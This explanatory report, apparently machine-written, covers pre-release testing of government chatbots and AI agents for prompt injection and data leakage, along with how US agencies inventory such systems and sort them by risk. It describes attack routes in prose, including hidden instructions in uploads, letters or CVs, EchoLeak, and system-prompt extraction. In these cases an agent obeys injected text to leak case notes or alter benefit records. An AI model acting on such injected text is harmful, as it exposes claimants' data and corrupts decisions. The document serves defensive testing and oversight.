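# Testing government chatbots and AI agents for prompt injection and data leakage before release

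## How a government chatbot works and where it can be attacked

A government chatbot is a program that a public body uses to answer people's questions in ordinary language. The Western Australian Government's advice to its agencies, *Government Public Facing Artificial Intelligence (AI) Chatbots (Large Language Models)*, describes public-facing chatbots as applications that use government data to give people information or services in response to what they type. A chatbot contains a large language model, which is software that has learned from a large amount of text to predict what should come next. Some public bodies also connect the model to other software so that it can look up or change records, and this kind of system is usually called an AI agent. The term "conversational agent" covers both chatbots and AI agents.

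These systems have two security problems. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the operator's. Data leakage is the disclosure of information to someone not entitled to it. To test for either before release, an agency has to know the parts of its system, because different attackers can get in through different parts.

### The path of one question

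Suppose a woman asks the chatbot on a benefits agency's website whether a part-time job will reduce her housing payment. Her question first goes through a guardrail, a separate check that can block or alter what a user sends. The application then searches a store of documents for the passages closest to her question and copies them. This step, called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), lets the chatbot answer from this year's rules without anyone retraining the model.

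Next the application assembles the prompt. It puts the system prompt first, which contains the operator's standing instructions to answer only questions about benefits, cite the source and not decide anyone's eligibility. It then adds the earlier turns of the conversation, the retrieved passages and the woman's question. The model processes all of this text and produces its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

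The model's output may be an answer or a tool call, which is a request for other software to do something, such as fetch the woman's current award. Ordinary software carries out the call with whatever permissions the agency has given the system, adds the result to the prompt and runs the model again. This loop can repeat many times. When the model produces an answer, another guardrail screens it for problems such as personal data. The woman then reads the answer, and the system logs the exchange.

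Text from outside the agency can enter at several points on that path. Six cyber security agencies from five countries say in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) that every component of an agent widens the attack surface, and that even a web search can carry an outsider's words into the prompt. Tools increase the possible harm. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that an injection that would only make a chatbot produce misleading text can lead to data theft or an irreversible action when the target is an agent.

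### One stream of text

The application's developers use tags to mark which part of the prompt is the system prompt and which is a retrieved web page. The model's makers train it to give the system prompt more authority than the user and to treat retrieved material only as information. But the model still processes everything, including the tags, as a single sequence of tokens.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how well role tags determine which role a model perceives in a text. They wrapped identical passages in different tags and trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity, so that the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. Then they gave the model text written in the style of one role but tagged as another. In their main case study, the classifier gave an 85% probability to the role the text sounded like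 and 2% to the role on its tag. The measure also predicted how often attacks succeeded. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out private data, the success rate rose from 2% where role confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on computer security, published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, one of its technical directors. The post challenges a comparison that many security professionals find natural. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. If a program pastes a visitor's text straight into an SQL command, the visitor can write part of the command. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database engine never treats the text as a command. A language model has no such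 separation between instructions and data, because it only predicts the next token. Filters, special training and markings around untrusted text are attempts to add that separation, so David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully removed in the way SQL injection can be.

David C prefers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In the classic confused-deputy flaw, someone with few privileges tricks a program with many into acting for them. Programmers can fix this flaw in an ordinary program, but with a language model they can only make the trick less likely and limit its effects. David C passes on the rule that while a model is processing text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. For example, a system reading a stranger's email should be able to do only what the agency would let the stranger do. If an agency can't tolerate the remaining risk,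 a language model may be the wrong choice for the job.

Is "never" too strong? Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, offer a proof that helps to locate the limit. Part of it concerns how well anything could tell trusted from untrusted text by looking only at the model's internal representations. If the two are equally common, the lowest achievable error rate is

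½ × (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 when the two sets of representations are distributed identically to 1 when they don't overlap at all. With a TV of 0.9, even the best possible classifier is wrong 5% of the time. The error reaches zero only if there is no overlap.

Overlap is certain for single tokens, since a word like "the" gets the same starting representation wherever it appears. Pant and colleagues assume, but do not prove, that overlap also occurs in the later, context-dependent representations that drive a refusal or a tool call. Measurements by Ye and colleagues make that assumption easy to accept. Even so, the theorem only rules out a guarantee and does not predict how often attacks will work.

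The result would not apply to a model with separate channels for trusted and untrusted text, or to a system in which software outside the model decides which actions may go ahead. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists similar designs as research directions, and describes today's delimiters and role labels as useful but not a hard boundary. An agency that buys its model can't redesign the channels, but it can put a checkpoint between the model and the case system. A checkpoint on actions can't verify whether advice is true, so it gives less protection to a chatbot that only produces text.

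### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines direct prompt injection as an attack in which the main user supplies instructions that are appended to more trusted ones, such as the system prompt.

In indirect prompt injection, the attacker needs no access to the system and instead writes something that the system will later process. David C's example is a job applicant who hides a line of text in a CV, knowing that a recruiter's software will pass the CV to a model for scoring. The recruiter, who is the user here, has done nothing wrong and may never see the line.

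NIST uses "jailbreak" for a direct attack meant to get round restrictions on what the model may output. The security researcher Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", complained that people kept using it when they meant jailbreaking (Willison, 2024). The blog post *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces his definitions, which distinguish the two by what is attacked. Prompt injection exploits an application that joins trusted text to untrusted text, while jailbreaking attacks the safety filters inside the model itself and works just as well without an application around it. In practice, a hostile user can attempt both in one message.

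The terms for these attacks are not yet settled. Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* points out that two standard catalogues of attacks, the OWASP Top 10 for language model applications and MITRE ATLAS, both classify jailbreaking as prompt injection. A supplier who promises a buyer "prompt injection protection" may therefore mean protection against any of the three attacks, or some mixture of them.

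Testers learn little about one attack route by testing another. Typing attacks into the chat box tests the input guardrail and the model's refusals, but a guardrail that screens only the user's messages won't check an instruction hidden in a PDF. Even among indirect injections, the result for one doesn't carry over to another. Ye and colleagues tested OpenAI models released in 2025 by planting a standard injection in a web page that an agent had to summarise. All but one of the models leaked a secret file in 0–2% of runs, and the exception leaked it in 26%. A differently written injection succeeded in 56–70% of runs on the same task.

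*Securing AI Adoption in the Public Sector*, by Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-IE), describes an imaginary citizen-information chatbot. Its builders test it separately against jailbreaks, direct injection, indirect injection, and attempts to reach internal content through the public interface.

### What can leak

The system prompt is the easiest thing to extract. NIST cites research in which a small set of fixed questions recovered more than 60% of the prompts for some combinations of model and dataset. A leaked prompt often does only modest harm, but the leak is serious if the prompt contains a password, an internal rule for spotting fraud or the name of an unannounced policy.

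Retrieved documents are exposed to the same techniques because they sit in the same prompt. An operator may intend the model to summarise a file in general terms, but NIST notes that a user can sometimes get the rows of a database or the text of a PDF by asking for them. If the retrieval step fetched a file that the user had no right to open, the file has in effect already leaked, and whether the user sees its contents depends on how the model responds. Other people's records leak this way, and they can also contain errors. Models sometimes attach a real email address to the wrong person, which harms both people.

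Conversation history is a less obvious risk. People tell a benefits chatbot about illnesses, debts and violent partners, whether or not it asks. That text stays in the conversation history, the log and any long-term memory the system keeps. David C recommends logging enough to spot an attack, potentially including the model's full input and output. This is sound advice, but it also gives the agency another store of sensitive data to protect.

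Agents also hold credentials, the secret keys or tokens they use to sign in to other systems. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that attackers can steal credentials that organisations leave unchanged for long periods, share among several agents or protect badly. The thief then acts under the agent's name, and the audit trail looks normal.

Some leaks happen without an attacker. Participants in *Fault Lines* (2026), a study of AI in British local government, described council staff secretly pasting internal case notes into public tools such as ChatGPT. One participant said their council had well over a thousand ChatGPT users a month. An approved internal assistant is partly a remedy for this, so refusing to release one also carries a security risk.

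### Three example systems

The risks depend heavily on what a system reads and what it can do, so it helps to have fixed cases. The three below are all set at the same fictional benefits agency.

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Public chatbot | Staff assistant | Benefits agent |
| Who uses it | Anyone, without signing in | Caseworkers, signed in | Claimants, signed in, who upload evidence |
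| What it reads | Published guidance | Internal guidance, correspondence and case notes | Uploaded documents and the claimant's case |
| What it can do | Answer | Search and answer | Update a case |
| Where outsiders' text gets in | The chat box | Letters and emails on file | The uploads |

Agent A, which is the same type of system as the British government's GOV.UK Chat, is the most exposed of the three, but a successful attack on it would do the least damage. Someone who tricks A through the chat gets the system prompt, or an embarrassing screenshot with the agency's name on it. To mislead *other* people, an attacker would normally have to get text into the documents that A retrieves. A small amount of text can be enough. *CivicShield* (2026), a proposed defence for government chatbots, cites an experiment in which five planted documents in a collection of a million gave attackers success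 rates of up to 90%. A is protected because only the agency's own publishers can add to its collection, and it would lose that protection if anyone else could.

Agent B can read a great deal but can't change anything. The chatbot in the Irish scenario has an internal version much like B, but its designers keep live case files and personal data out of the index. B's index includes case notes because caseworkers want them. A curious employee might use B to read about a neighbour. An outsider might send the agency a letter with hidden instructions and wait for a caseworker's search to bring it up. Qi and colleagues describe EchoLeak, a similar flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that has since been patched. A specially written email could expose an organisation's data without anyone clicking on anything.

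An attacker can use Agent C to take actions, which makes it another example of the confused deputy problem. C compares a document such as a payslip or tenancy agreement with the claimant's file and changes the record, including details such as income or bank account. A caseworker still makes the final award, but works from the record C has changed. A claimant could upload a document with hidden text that gets C to change the record and raise their entitlement. A third party, such as a dishonest adviser who prepares the paperwork, could use the same method to redirect the payment. If C's service account can open every case when it needs only one, a successful injection may also reach other claimants' files.

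The six agencies say that organisations should use agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and C's task is neither. Official advice on agents is still changing. The NCSC published interim recommendations in August 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that they start with the question of how much autonomy, if any, a system needs, and that formal guidance will replace them. An agency might limit C's autonomy by letting it propose a change and having a caseworker make it.

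### What is particular to government

Much of the above also applies to banks and hospitals, which hold sensitive records too. The first difference is that people often have little choice about giving their data to a government. A claimant who declines to disclose income, household members or a medical condition doesn't get the benefit, and a taxpayer has no choice at all. People who never agreed to a risk have a stronger complaint when something goes wrong, and the law often reflects this. *Fault Lines* attributes the public sector's greater caution to its legal environment, above all for material such as children's records. *CivicShield* lists the protected categories that a US government chatbot may handle, including personal information under the Privacy Act and "controlled unclassified information", which is not secret but must still be safeguarded by agencies.

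People also cannot switch providers, as they could with a bank, because only one agency pays the housing benefit. The WA Government therefore tells its agencies to let people opt out of dealing with an AI system and to offer another way to get the service. Opting out protects a citizen from Agent A's mistakes, but it does less for a claimant whose notes are in Agent B's index, because staff use B without asking the claimant.

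Public bodies also have to disclose information that a company could keep private. In several countries, an agency must tell the public that the system exists. Under the Irish guidelines, the chatbot tells people at the point of use that they are dealing with an AI assistant, and the department works out in advance which incidents it must report to regulators. Freedom-of-information laws may also require the agency to release the system prompt or test reports. An agency would therefore be unwise to rely on secrecy about how the system works to keep it secure.

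## How agencies list the chatbots and agents they run

US federal agencies tell the public how they use AI through lists called use case inventories. Each year, an agency fills in a questionnaire about each use and sends it to the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which combines the public versions into one file. A security tester can often learn from this file that a chatbot exists, who supplied it and whether it involves personal data, but not much about how someone might attack it.

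### From the agency to the public file

The inventories began with an executive order in 2020, and Congress later wrote the requirement into law. The current instructions are OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting*, which exempts the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies from the inventory. Other agencies may leave out AI in national security systems and most basic and applied research. They must list all other AI uses, whether they built the AI or bought it, including AI that is only one feature of a larger product. If an agency is unsure whether to list a use, it should include it.

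Each entry describes a use case, meaning a specific scenario in which AI helps an agency do its work, so one product can have several entries. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a report from the think tank Brookings, describes agencies that listed the same tool several times for different offices and gave it different risk classifications.

The agency also assigns each use to one of four stages. The counts below come from AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent register rebuilt from OMB's file. The last row counts the rest of the 3,611 entries.

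| Stage | Meaning | Entries in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment | The agency is developing or acquiring it | 1,479 |
| Pilot | The agency is trying it out in a limited way | 440 |
| Deployed | The agency has authorized it or uses it for its work | 1,040 |
| Retired | The agency listed it last year and has since stopped | 314 |
| No stage given | | 338 |

A pilot can be as exposed to attack as a full release. If the fictional benefits agency tries out Agent C with a few dozen claimants, the uploads come from real outsiders and the case files are real. But OMB's question about whether pre-deployment testing was done applies only to high-impact uses that are already fully deployed, so an agency doesn't have to answer it for a chatbot that is in a pilot or a week away from release.

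For the 2025 inventory, agencies were originally due to send their lists to OMB by November 4 and publish them by December 2, according to internal guidance described in FedScoop's *Trump White House issues internal federal guidance on AI reporting* and its later coverage. OMB moved the dates to December 22 and January 28, 2026, after a 43-day government shutdown. Some agencies took longer, including the Environmental Protection Agency, which first posted its list on February 10 and revised it in April and May, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026). OMB encourages agencies to keep their public lists current but requires updates only about the risk practices for high-impact uses, so a chatbot listed as "pre-deployment" in December could have gone live in January without anyone changing its entry.

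Agencies may withhold a use from the public list if publishing it would conflict with the law, for example where a Freedom of Information Act exemption applies. If only some details are sensitive, they must publish the rest. OMB explicitly bars agencies from withholding a use because the public never sees it, or because the entry would be embarrassing or would reveal inefficiency. An agency that has waived a risk practice for a withheld use must still publish the number of waivers.

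Agencies seem to withhold few entries entirely. AI Analytics counts 24 withheld entries, 15 of them from NASA. The Department of Justice (2025) said that it held back some details about law enforcement from the previous inventory, but leaned towards releasing part of an entry rather than none of it. If a tester finds an entry uninformative, the cause is usually more likely to be the questions asked or careless answers than secrecy.

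### The fields that matter for security

OMB's guidance has 23 fields that can apply to any individually listed use, and nine more on risk management for deployed high-impact uses. Five of the 23 are the most directly relevant to security.

| Field | What a tester can learn | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | Whether real people may already be using the system | What testing came before that stage |
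| High-impact status | Whether the agency must apply minimum risk practices | How much damage an attacker could do |
| Vendor | Who supplied the system, if the agency didn't build it | Which model and version it runs on |
| Authorization to operate (ATO) | Whether an official has accepted the security risk of an associated system | Whether the assessors tried prompt injection |
| Personal data | Whether the use involves personal information that the agency maintains | Which records, and who can reach them through the system |

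A "yes" in the ATO field is weak evidence about prompt injection. An agency states whether the use has an "associated" authorization and names the system, which may be a large cloud platform with the chatbot as one small part. Brookings also points out that officials grant an ATO after a security assessment at a single point in time, although major changes usually lead to another assessment. A "yes" is still a good reason to ask for the assessment report.

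Claimants will type personal details into Agent A, and its logs will keep them. But an official might reasonably answer "no" in the personal data field, because A reads only published guidance.

There is also a field for data, but agencies use it to describe the data used to train, fine-tune or evaluate the model. Agent B's developers may not have used the case notes in its index for any of these purposes. B fetches the notes when a caseworker asks a question, so the agency could fill in the field accurately without mentioning them. Retrieved data like these notes makes up most of what could leak from a system built on retrieval-augmented generation.

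Empty fields are hard to interpret because whether a field is blank depends more on the agency than on the system. Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026), in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, linked entries for the same uses across the three inventories from 2023 to 2025. For four questions that agencies had to answer about the same uses in both 2024 and 2025, one agency supplied 89% of the answers added in 2025, and a different agency accounted for 84% of the answers that had disappeared since 2024.

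Entries were hard to link from one year to the next because many lacked identifying numbers. OMB allows agencies to remove these numbers from their public lists, and 704 of the 3,611 entries in the 2025 file have none. The 2024 file had no identifiers. Das and colleagues matched identical titles first, then used an algorithm to propose pairs with similar titles and descriptions, and checked the likely pairs by hand. This gave them 1,332 matches between 2024 and 2025. They did not treat the unmatched entries as new or discontinued, because an agency might have renamed, merged or split them. Anyone who wants to follow one chatbot from pilot to release may have to match entries in the same way.

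### A staff assistant in a single row

OMB considers it impractical for agencies to describe every use of ordinary commercial software separately, so it lets them report 20 common uses together on a shorter form. These include drafting documents, summarising long reports, generating code and booking travel. Another is "Searching for agency information using a knowledge retrieval system", which fairly describes Agent B.

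The form has only five columns: the use, examples of commercial products, a yes-or-no answer, the name of the product the agency uses, and an estimated number of licences or users. OSHRC's *Consolidated AI Use Cases* (2025) is a copy filled in by the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, a small agency that decides workplace safety disputes. It lists ChatGPT and Gemini as examples for knowledge retrieval, and OSHRC answered "no" for that use.

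The US International Trade Commission (USITC) answered "yes". In USITC's *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026), the row for knowledge retrieval lists only the product, Microsoft 365 Copilot, and the number of users, 1–100. The commission listed no uses outside the commercial form.

If the benefits agency built Agent B on the same product, B could appear the same way. A reader couldn't tell whether B searched the staff holiday policy or thousands of people's case notes, or whether its index included letters from outsiders. The form has no column for the stage, the ATO or personal data. This gap is serious because Microsoft 365 Copilot had the EchoLeak flaw.

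As a safeguard, agencies must give any high-impact use its own entry, even if it runs on commercial software. B might not qualify, because a use is high-impact only if the AI's output is a principal basis for a significant decision or action. The agency could argue that its caseworkers base their decisions on the evidence and use B only to find it, but the case notes would be just as sensitive.

Agencies differ in where they list the same product. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* found 102 individual entries that ran on some version of Copilot, while other agencies listed their Copilot uses on the short form for commercial uses. The Department of Energy publishes the two lists as separate spreadsheets on its *DOE AI Use Case Inventory* page, so a tester who opens only the main one will miss the commercial uses.

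The commercial tools may well be the most widely used conversational systems in the government. Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, said that more than three quarters of the large agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act had reported giving at least one major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees (FedScoop, *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). An agency can cover thousands of users with one line in the federal inventory. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026), a study of how organisations use AI, calls the inventory close to a census, which describes the individual entries reasonably well but staff chatbots poorly.

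### What the 2025 totals count

The 2025 inventory contains 3,611 individual entries, of which agencies classified 445, or about 12%, as high-impact. The Department of Veterans Affairs has nearly half of these, with 215, followed by Justice with 114 and Homeland Security with 55. The Department of Health and Human Services has the longest list, at 447 entries, but classified only two as high-impact. The Social Security Administration, the closest real counterpart to the fictional benefits agency, has 33 entries, nine of them high-impact. Brookings found that 17 of the 33 support service delivery or benefits processing.

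AI Analytics warns that a text search for "high-impact" will also count 110 entries labeled "Presumed High-Impact, but Not High-impact", which wrongly raises the total to 555.

Published accounts also disagree about how fast the inventory grew. Government Executive reports a rise of 105% from 1,757 uses in 2024, while FedScoop reports nearly 70%. Both calculations are correct, but they start from different versions of the 2024 inventory. The CIO Council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* (2024) describes a first consolidated file that was current on December 16, 2024. OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2025) lists 2,133 uses from 41 agencies as of January 23, 2025. Justice, which contributed 240 entries, was probably among the agencies added late, since its inventory page is dated January 21. The later total is more complete, so 69% is the better figure.

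Even that figure overstates the growth in actual use. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425, but its spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had mainly added research and development to what it reported and had not greatly changed its use of AI. Entries from the rest of the government still grew by about 1,000.

The number of agencies is less certain. Brookings and AI Analytics both count 41 for 2025, while Government Executive gives 56 "submitting agencies". The most likely explanation is that 41 agencies have individual entries in the file, and the larger number includes bodies such as the International Trade Commission that submitted only the commercial form. None of these sources confirms this explanation.

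There is no reliable count of the chatbots and other conversational systems among the 3,611 entries, because OMB doesn't have a field for them. *The Reality of Artificial Intelligence for Government Agencies* (Rea, 2026) puts the number of chatbots across government at 180 or more but gives neither a source nor a counting rule. A researcher could search the names and descriptions for words such as "chatbot", "assistant" and "Copilot", but would include some entries wrongly and miss others. "Copilot" also picks up GitHub Copilot, which programmers use to write code. "Chat" would find ChatCDC, a general-purpose chatbot at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but could easily miss SCOUT, the Patent and Trademark Office's chatbot for drafting emails and researching documents. A search of the main file would also miss any assistant that an agency had reported only on the commercial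 form.

*GovChat*, a research project, used press releases and public records requests rather than agency inventories to catalogue generative AI chatbots at 53 federal agencies, 50 states and 77 local governments. The project also obtained 3,216 conversations from 15 state and local jurisdictions, which shows that chatbot logs can become public through an ordinary records request, without an attack.

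Agents are even harder to find. The 2025 guidance doesn't mention them by name, but OMB uses the definition of AI from a 2018 defence act, which includes an "intelligent software agent", so Agent C belongs in the inventory. However, the agency would answer the same questions about C as about a chatbot that can only talk. A reader wouldn't learn that C changes case records unless an official mentioned it in the free-text description of outputs. OMB does not appear to have published instructions for the 2026 inventory by early December 2026, though it may have issued some privately, since the 2025 guidance first circulated only inside the government.

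### Records that describe one system in depth

In the UK, public bodies instead publish a separate document about each tool under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. Each document starts with a short description for general readers, then covers who is responsible for the tool, how staff use it in decisions, what models and data it relies on, and what risks the body has identified. The record for GOV.UK Chat, for example, has far more detail than would fit in a spreadsheet row. Such long documents take effort to write and are hard to compare, so the British format is better for studying a single system, while the American format is more useful for counting systems.

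A detailed register can still omit information a tester needs. In earlier research on Canada's federal AI register, Das and colleagues found that it emphasized technical capabilities and efficiency, and largely left out staff training, human judgment and how agencies handle uncertainty. They also cite a survey of registers in 72 countries, which found that governments rarely request information about risks or outside evaluation. Some governments use a register to control releases. A comparison of Chinese and British registers, which they also cite, found purposes ranging from public disclosure to approval before a product reaches the market. The US inventory is only for reporting, so an agency doesn't need OMB to approve an entry before it launches a chatbot.

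### The missing fields

A tester planning an attack on Agent B or C would want five more facts about the agent. OMB has no dedicated field for any of them, and the British template only partly covers them.

The first is the system's content sources, meaning every collection it reads from and who can add to each one. Agent B's sources include incoming letters, so the tester would know to plant an instruction in a letter and check whether a caseworker's search triggers it.

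The tester also needs a list of tools, with the permissions behind each. Agent C's tool can update a case, but the possible damage depends on whether its service account can open one claimant's file or every claimant's. OMB's questions don't cover this difference in access.

The model version matters because vendors replace models, sometimes without the customer doing anything. The tests by Ye and colleagues showed that the same injection can succeed at very different rates on one vendor's models, so a tester learns little from an entry that names only the vendor.

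The last missing field is the date of the most recent test. Agencies with deployed high-impact uses report whether pre-deployment testing has taken place, but a "yes" for a test two years ago looks the same as a "yes" for one last week. If the test date were listed with the model version, an official could see when an agency had tested a model it no longer runs.

A public list of Agent C's tools and permissions would save an attacker a lot of work. An agency can leave the five columns out of its public inventory and add them to its internal one, so that its testers would know where to begin.

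## How agencies sort these systems by risk

For testing, the most important answer in a federal inventory entry is whether the system is high-impact, because agencies must test high-impact systems before release. Officials decide this by looking at which decisions the AI's output is used for. A separate security process rates the harm that a leak or a corrupted record would cause. Some security researchers prefer to look at how an attacker's words could get into a system and how data could get out. These methods often give different results for the same system, and the results differ most for the fictional Agent B, the staff assistant that searches case notes.

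### The high-impact test

The test dates from April 2025, when OMB's director issued the memorandum known as M-25-21. In it, Vought (2025), in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, defines AI as high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for something an agency decides or does, and if the result has a significant, material, legal or binding effect on any of the following:

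- the civil rights, civil liberties or privacy of a person or organisation
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programs
- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets or resources, including valuable property and information that the government has marked as sensitive or classified

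Almost any decision about a housing payment has one of these effects, so at a benefits agency the argument will usually be about "principal basis". Vought doesn't define the phrase, but he writes "a" principal basis, which seems to allow a decision to have more than one. He also says AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so having a caseworker sign off an award doesn't automatically take Agent C out of the category.

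The memorandum also lists 15 categories that OMB presumes to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis, the identification of criminal suspects, immigration risk assessments and federal hiring. The category most relevant to the benefits agency covers people's ability to apply for critical services and benefits, decisions on their requests and continued eligibility, fraud detection, and penalties.

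An official who thinks a listed use isn't high-impact must put the reasons in writing and notify the agency's chief AI officer, who oversees its use of AI. The official doesn't need the chief AI officer's approval, but the chief AI officer can declare any use high-impact at any time, and must give OMB the written determination if asked. The agency must also publish a summary of each determination and its justification, unless the law or government policy prevents it.

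Agencies reported 110 such entries in 2025. Valerie Wirtschafter, who analysed the inventory for Brookings, told FedScoop that many agencies argued that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision, a definition she called "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, thought the phrase might confuse some officials and give others a loophole. She thought it was much easier to tell whether AI is part of a decision-making process at all.

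The Biden-era test asked whether AI would "control or significantly influence" an outcome. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found that 175 of those flagged under the old test, about 85%, kept a high-impact label under the new one. Another 32 lost it, more than half of them on "principal basis" grounds, and eight uses gained it. The uses that lost the label include tools for triaging threats at FBI field offices. The comparison can't show how agencies would have classified newer uses under the old test.

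Agencies are still arguing over which systems belong in the stricter category. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, thinks AI that supports the evaluation of applicants probably falls outside that category. Pre-employment screening is on OMB's list of uses presumed to fall within it, so the argument depends on whether the AI supports a judgment or is a principal basis for it.

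Agencies also differ in how they decide. According to FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* (2025), a working group at the Department of Energy wrote a checklist, while the Department of Transportation has a committee that advises its chief data and AI officer on possible effects on rights or safety.

### The data risks that the memorandum leaves out

An official could apply the high-impact test carefully without ever considering data leaks. Vought defines "risks from the use of AI" as risks to the efficacy, safety, fairness, lawfulness and similar qualities of a decision or action that results from using AI. He excludes risks to the privacy, security and confidentiality of data used to train a model or given to it as input. In a system that uses retrieval-augmented generation, that input includes the retrieved case notes and whatever the user types.

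Manipulation still counts as a risk from the use of AI, because Vought's list of factors that can create such risk includes someone purposely getting an AI to misclassify what it is given. Prompt injection therefore falls partly inside the definition and partly outside it. If hidden text in a payslip gets Agent C to raise a claimant's entitlement, the definition covers the attack because it has corrupted a decision. The definition doesn't cover an attack in which hidden text in a letter gets Agent B to disclose another claimant's notes, because what that attack exposes is input data.

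The high-impact definition fits leaks badly. It concerns output that serves as a basis for a decision or action, but when a chatbot leaks a case note, the output is itself the harm. A cautious chief AI officer could still read the definition broadly enough to include the second attack, because privacy is one of the six effects it lists.

Vought doesn't say which process should handle the excluded risks, only that the authorization to operate (ATO) process still applies and is separate from the review of AI risks. In practice the excluded risks fall to the ATO, since its purpose is to protect the information on a system. The two offices responsible look at different things, because M-25-21 applies only to a system's AI functions while an ATO covers the whole system. Each could reasonably assume that the other had dealt with prompt injection.

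### Rating the harm from a security failure

The ATO process starts with a rating method set out in NIST's *Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 199, Standards for Security Categorization* (2004). Officials rate the possible harm from each of three kinds of loss: loss of confidentiality, when someone discloses information without authority; loss of integrity, when someone changes or destroys it without authority; and loss of availability, when people can't get to the information or the system when they need it.

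| Level | Expected effect | Harm to individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Limited | Minor |
| Moderate | Serious | Significant, but without death or life-threatening injury |
| High | Severe or catastrophic | May include death or life-threatening injury |

Officials first rate each type of information that the system holds. For each kind of loss, the system then takes the highest rating of any type:

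system rating = max(rating of type 1, rating of type 2, …)

In NIST's example, a purchasing system holds sensitive contract information, rated moderate for confidentiality and integrity and low for availability, and routine administrative information, rated low on all three. The system as a whole is therefore rated moderate for confidentiality and integrity and low for availability. The agency uses these ratings to choose a starting set of security controls, adjusts the set to local conditions, and assesses whether the controls work. A senior official then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

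Agent B rightly gets a high confidentiality rating on this scale. Most of the notes in its index would cause embarrassment or financial harm if they leaked, but a few probably give the new address of someone who has left a violent partner, and disclosing one of those could get a person killed. A few such notes are enough because a system takes the highest rating given to any of the information it holds.

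The rating measures how bad a loss would be, regardless of how it might happen. A keyword search page over the same notes would get the same rating as B, although nobody can give a search page instructions by mailing a letter to the agency. B and Agent C would also get the same rating if they held the same files, even though only C can change them. The agency has to account for these differences when it chooses controls.

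Federal guidance on that choice is unfinished. NIST is developing "overlays", which its *COSAiS Use Cases* describes as ways to customise its standard catalogue of controls for one kind of technology. It plans overlays for language model assistants, single agents and groups of agents. As of October 20, 2026, the project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026), offered an outline only for predictive AI, such as software that reviews résumés.

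The project's title comes from a September 29 executive order that tells agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now.

### Sorting by exposure to attack

Officials could complete both of these ratings without finding out whether a stranger's text can reach the model. Willison's method starts with that question. He argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that an attacker can easily steal data from a system with three capabilities:

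- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any route by which an attacker's text or images could reach the model
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry the data out

The attacker plants an instruction in the content, the model follows it and fetches the private data, and the system sends the data out. The attack fails if any one of the capabilities is missing. Willison interprets the ability to send data out broadly. A web request can carry stolen data in its address, and so can an automatically loaded image or a link that the user clicks.

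Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers have found this weakness since 2023, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Copilot. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. He is deeply suspicious of guardrail products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because 95% is a failing grade in web security. An attacker can keep rewording the instruction until one version gets through.

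Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta. It recommends that, until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of three properties in one session: it processes untrustworthy input, has access to sensitive systems or private data, and can change something or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should not act without supervision, such as a person's approval.

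One of Meta's examples is a public travel assistant that reads the web and has access to the traveller's private details. It has to ask a person to confirm every booking or payment, and it can't visit web addresses it has made up. An agent can also change its configuration partway through a session. It might browse the web first, then permanently lose the ability to communicate externally before it opens internal files.

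Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed Meta's rule because it covers harmful actions as well as data theft, while his own trifecta covers only data theft. But posting on the forum Hacker News as simonw (2025), he soon pointed out that Meta's diagram wrongly marks an agent as "safe" if it combines untrusted input with the power to change things but has no private data. A complaints agent with no private data could still be tricked into filing thousands of false complaints.

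Meta acknowledges that the rule also doesn't address misinformation in an agent's answers and won't help if the person supervising the agent approves every request without reading it. Meta treats the rule as a supplement to ordinary precautions, such as giving software as few permissions as possible.

### Schemes elsewhere

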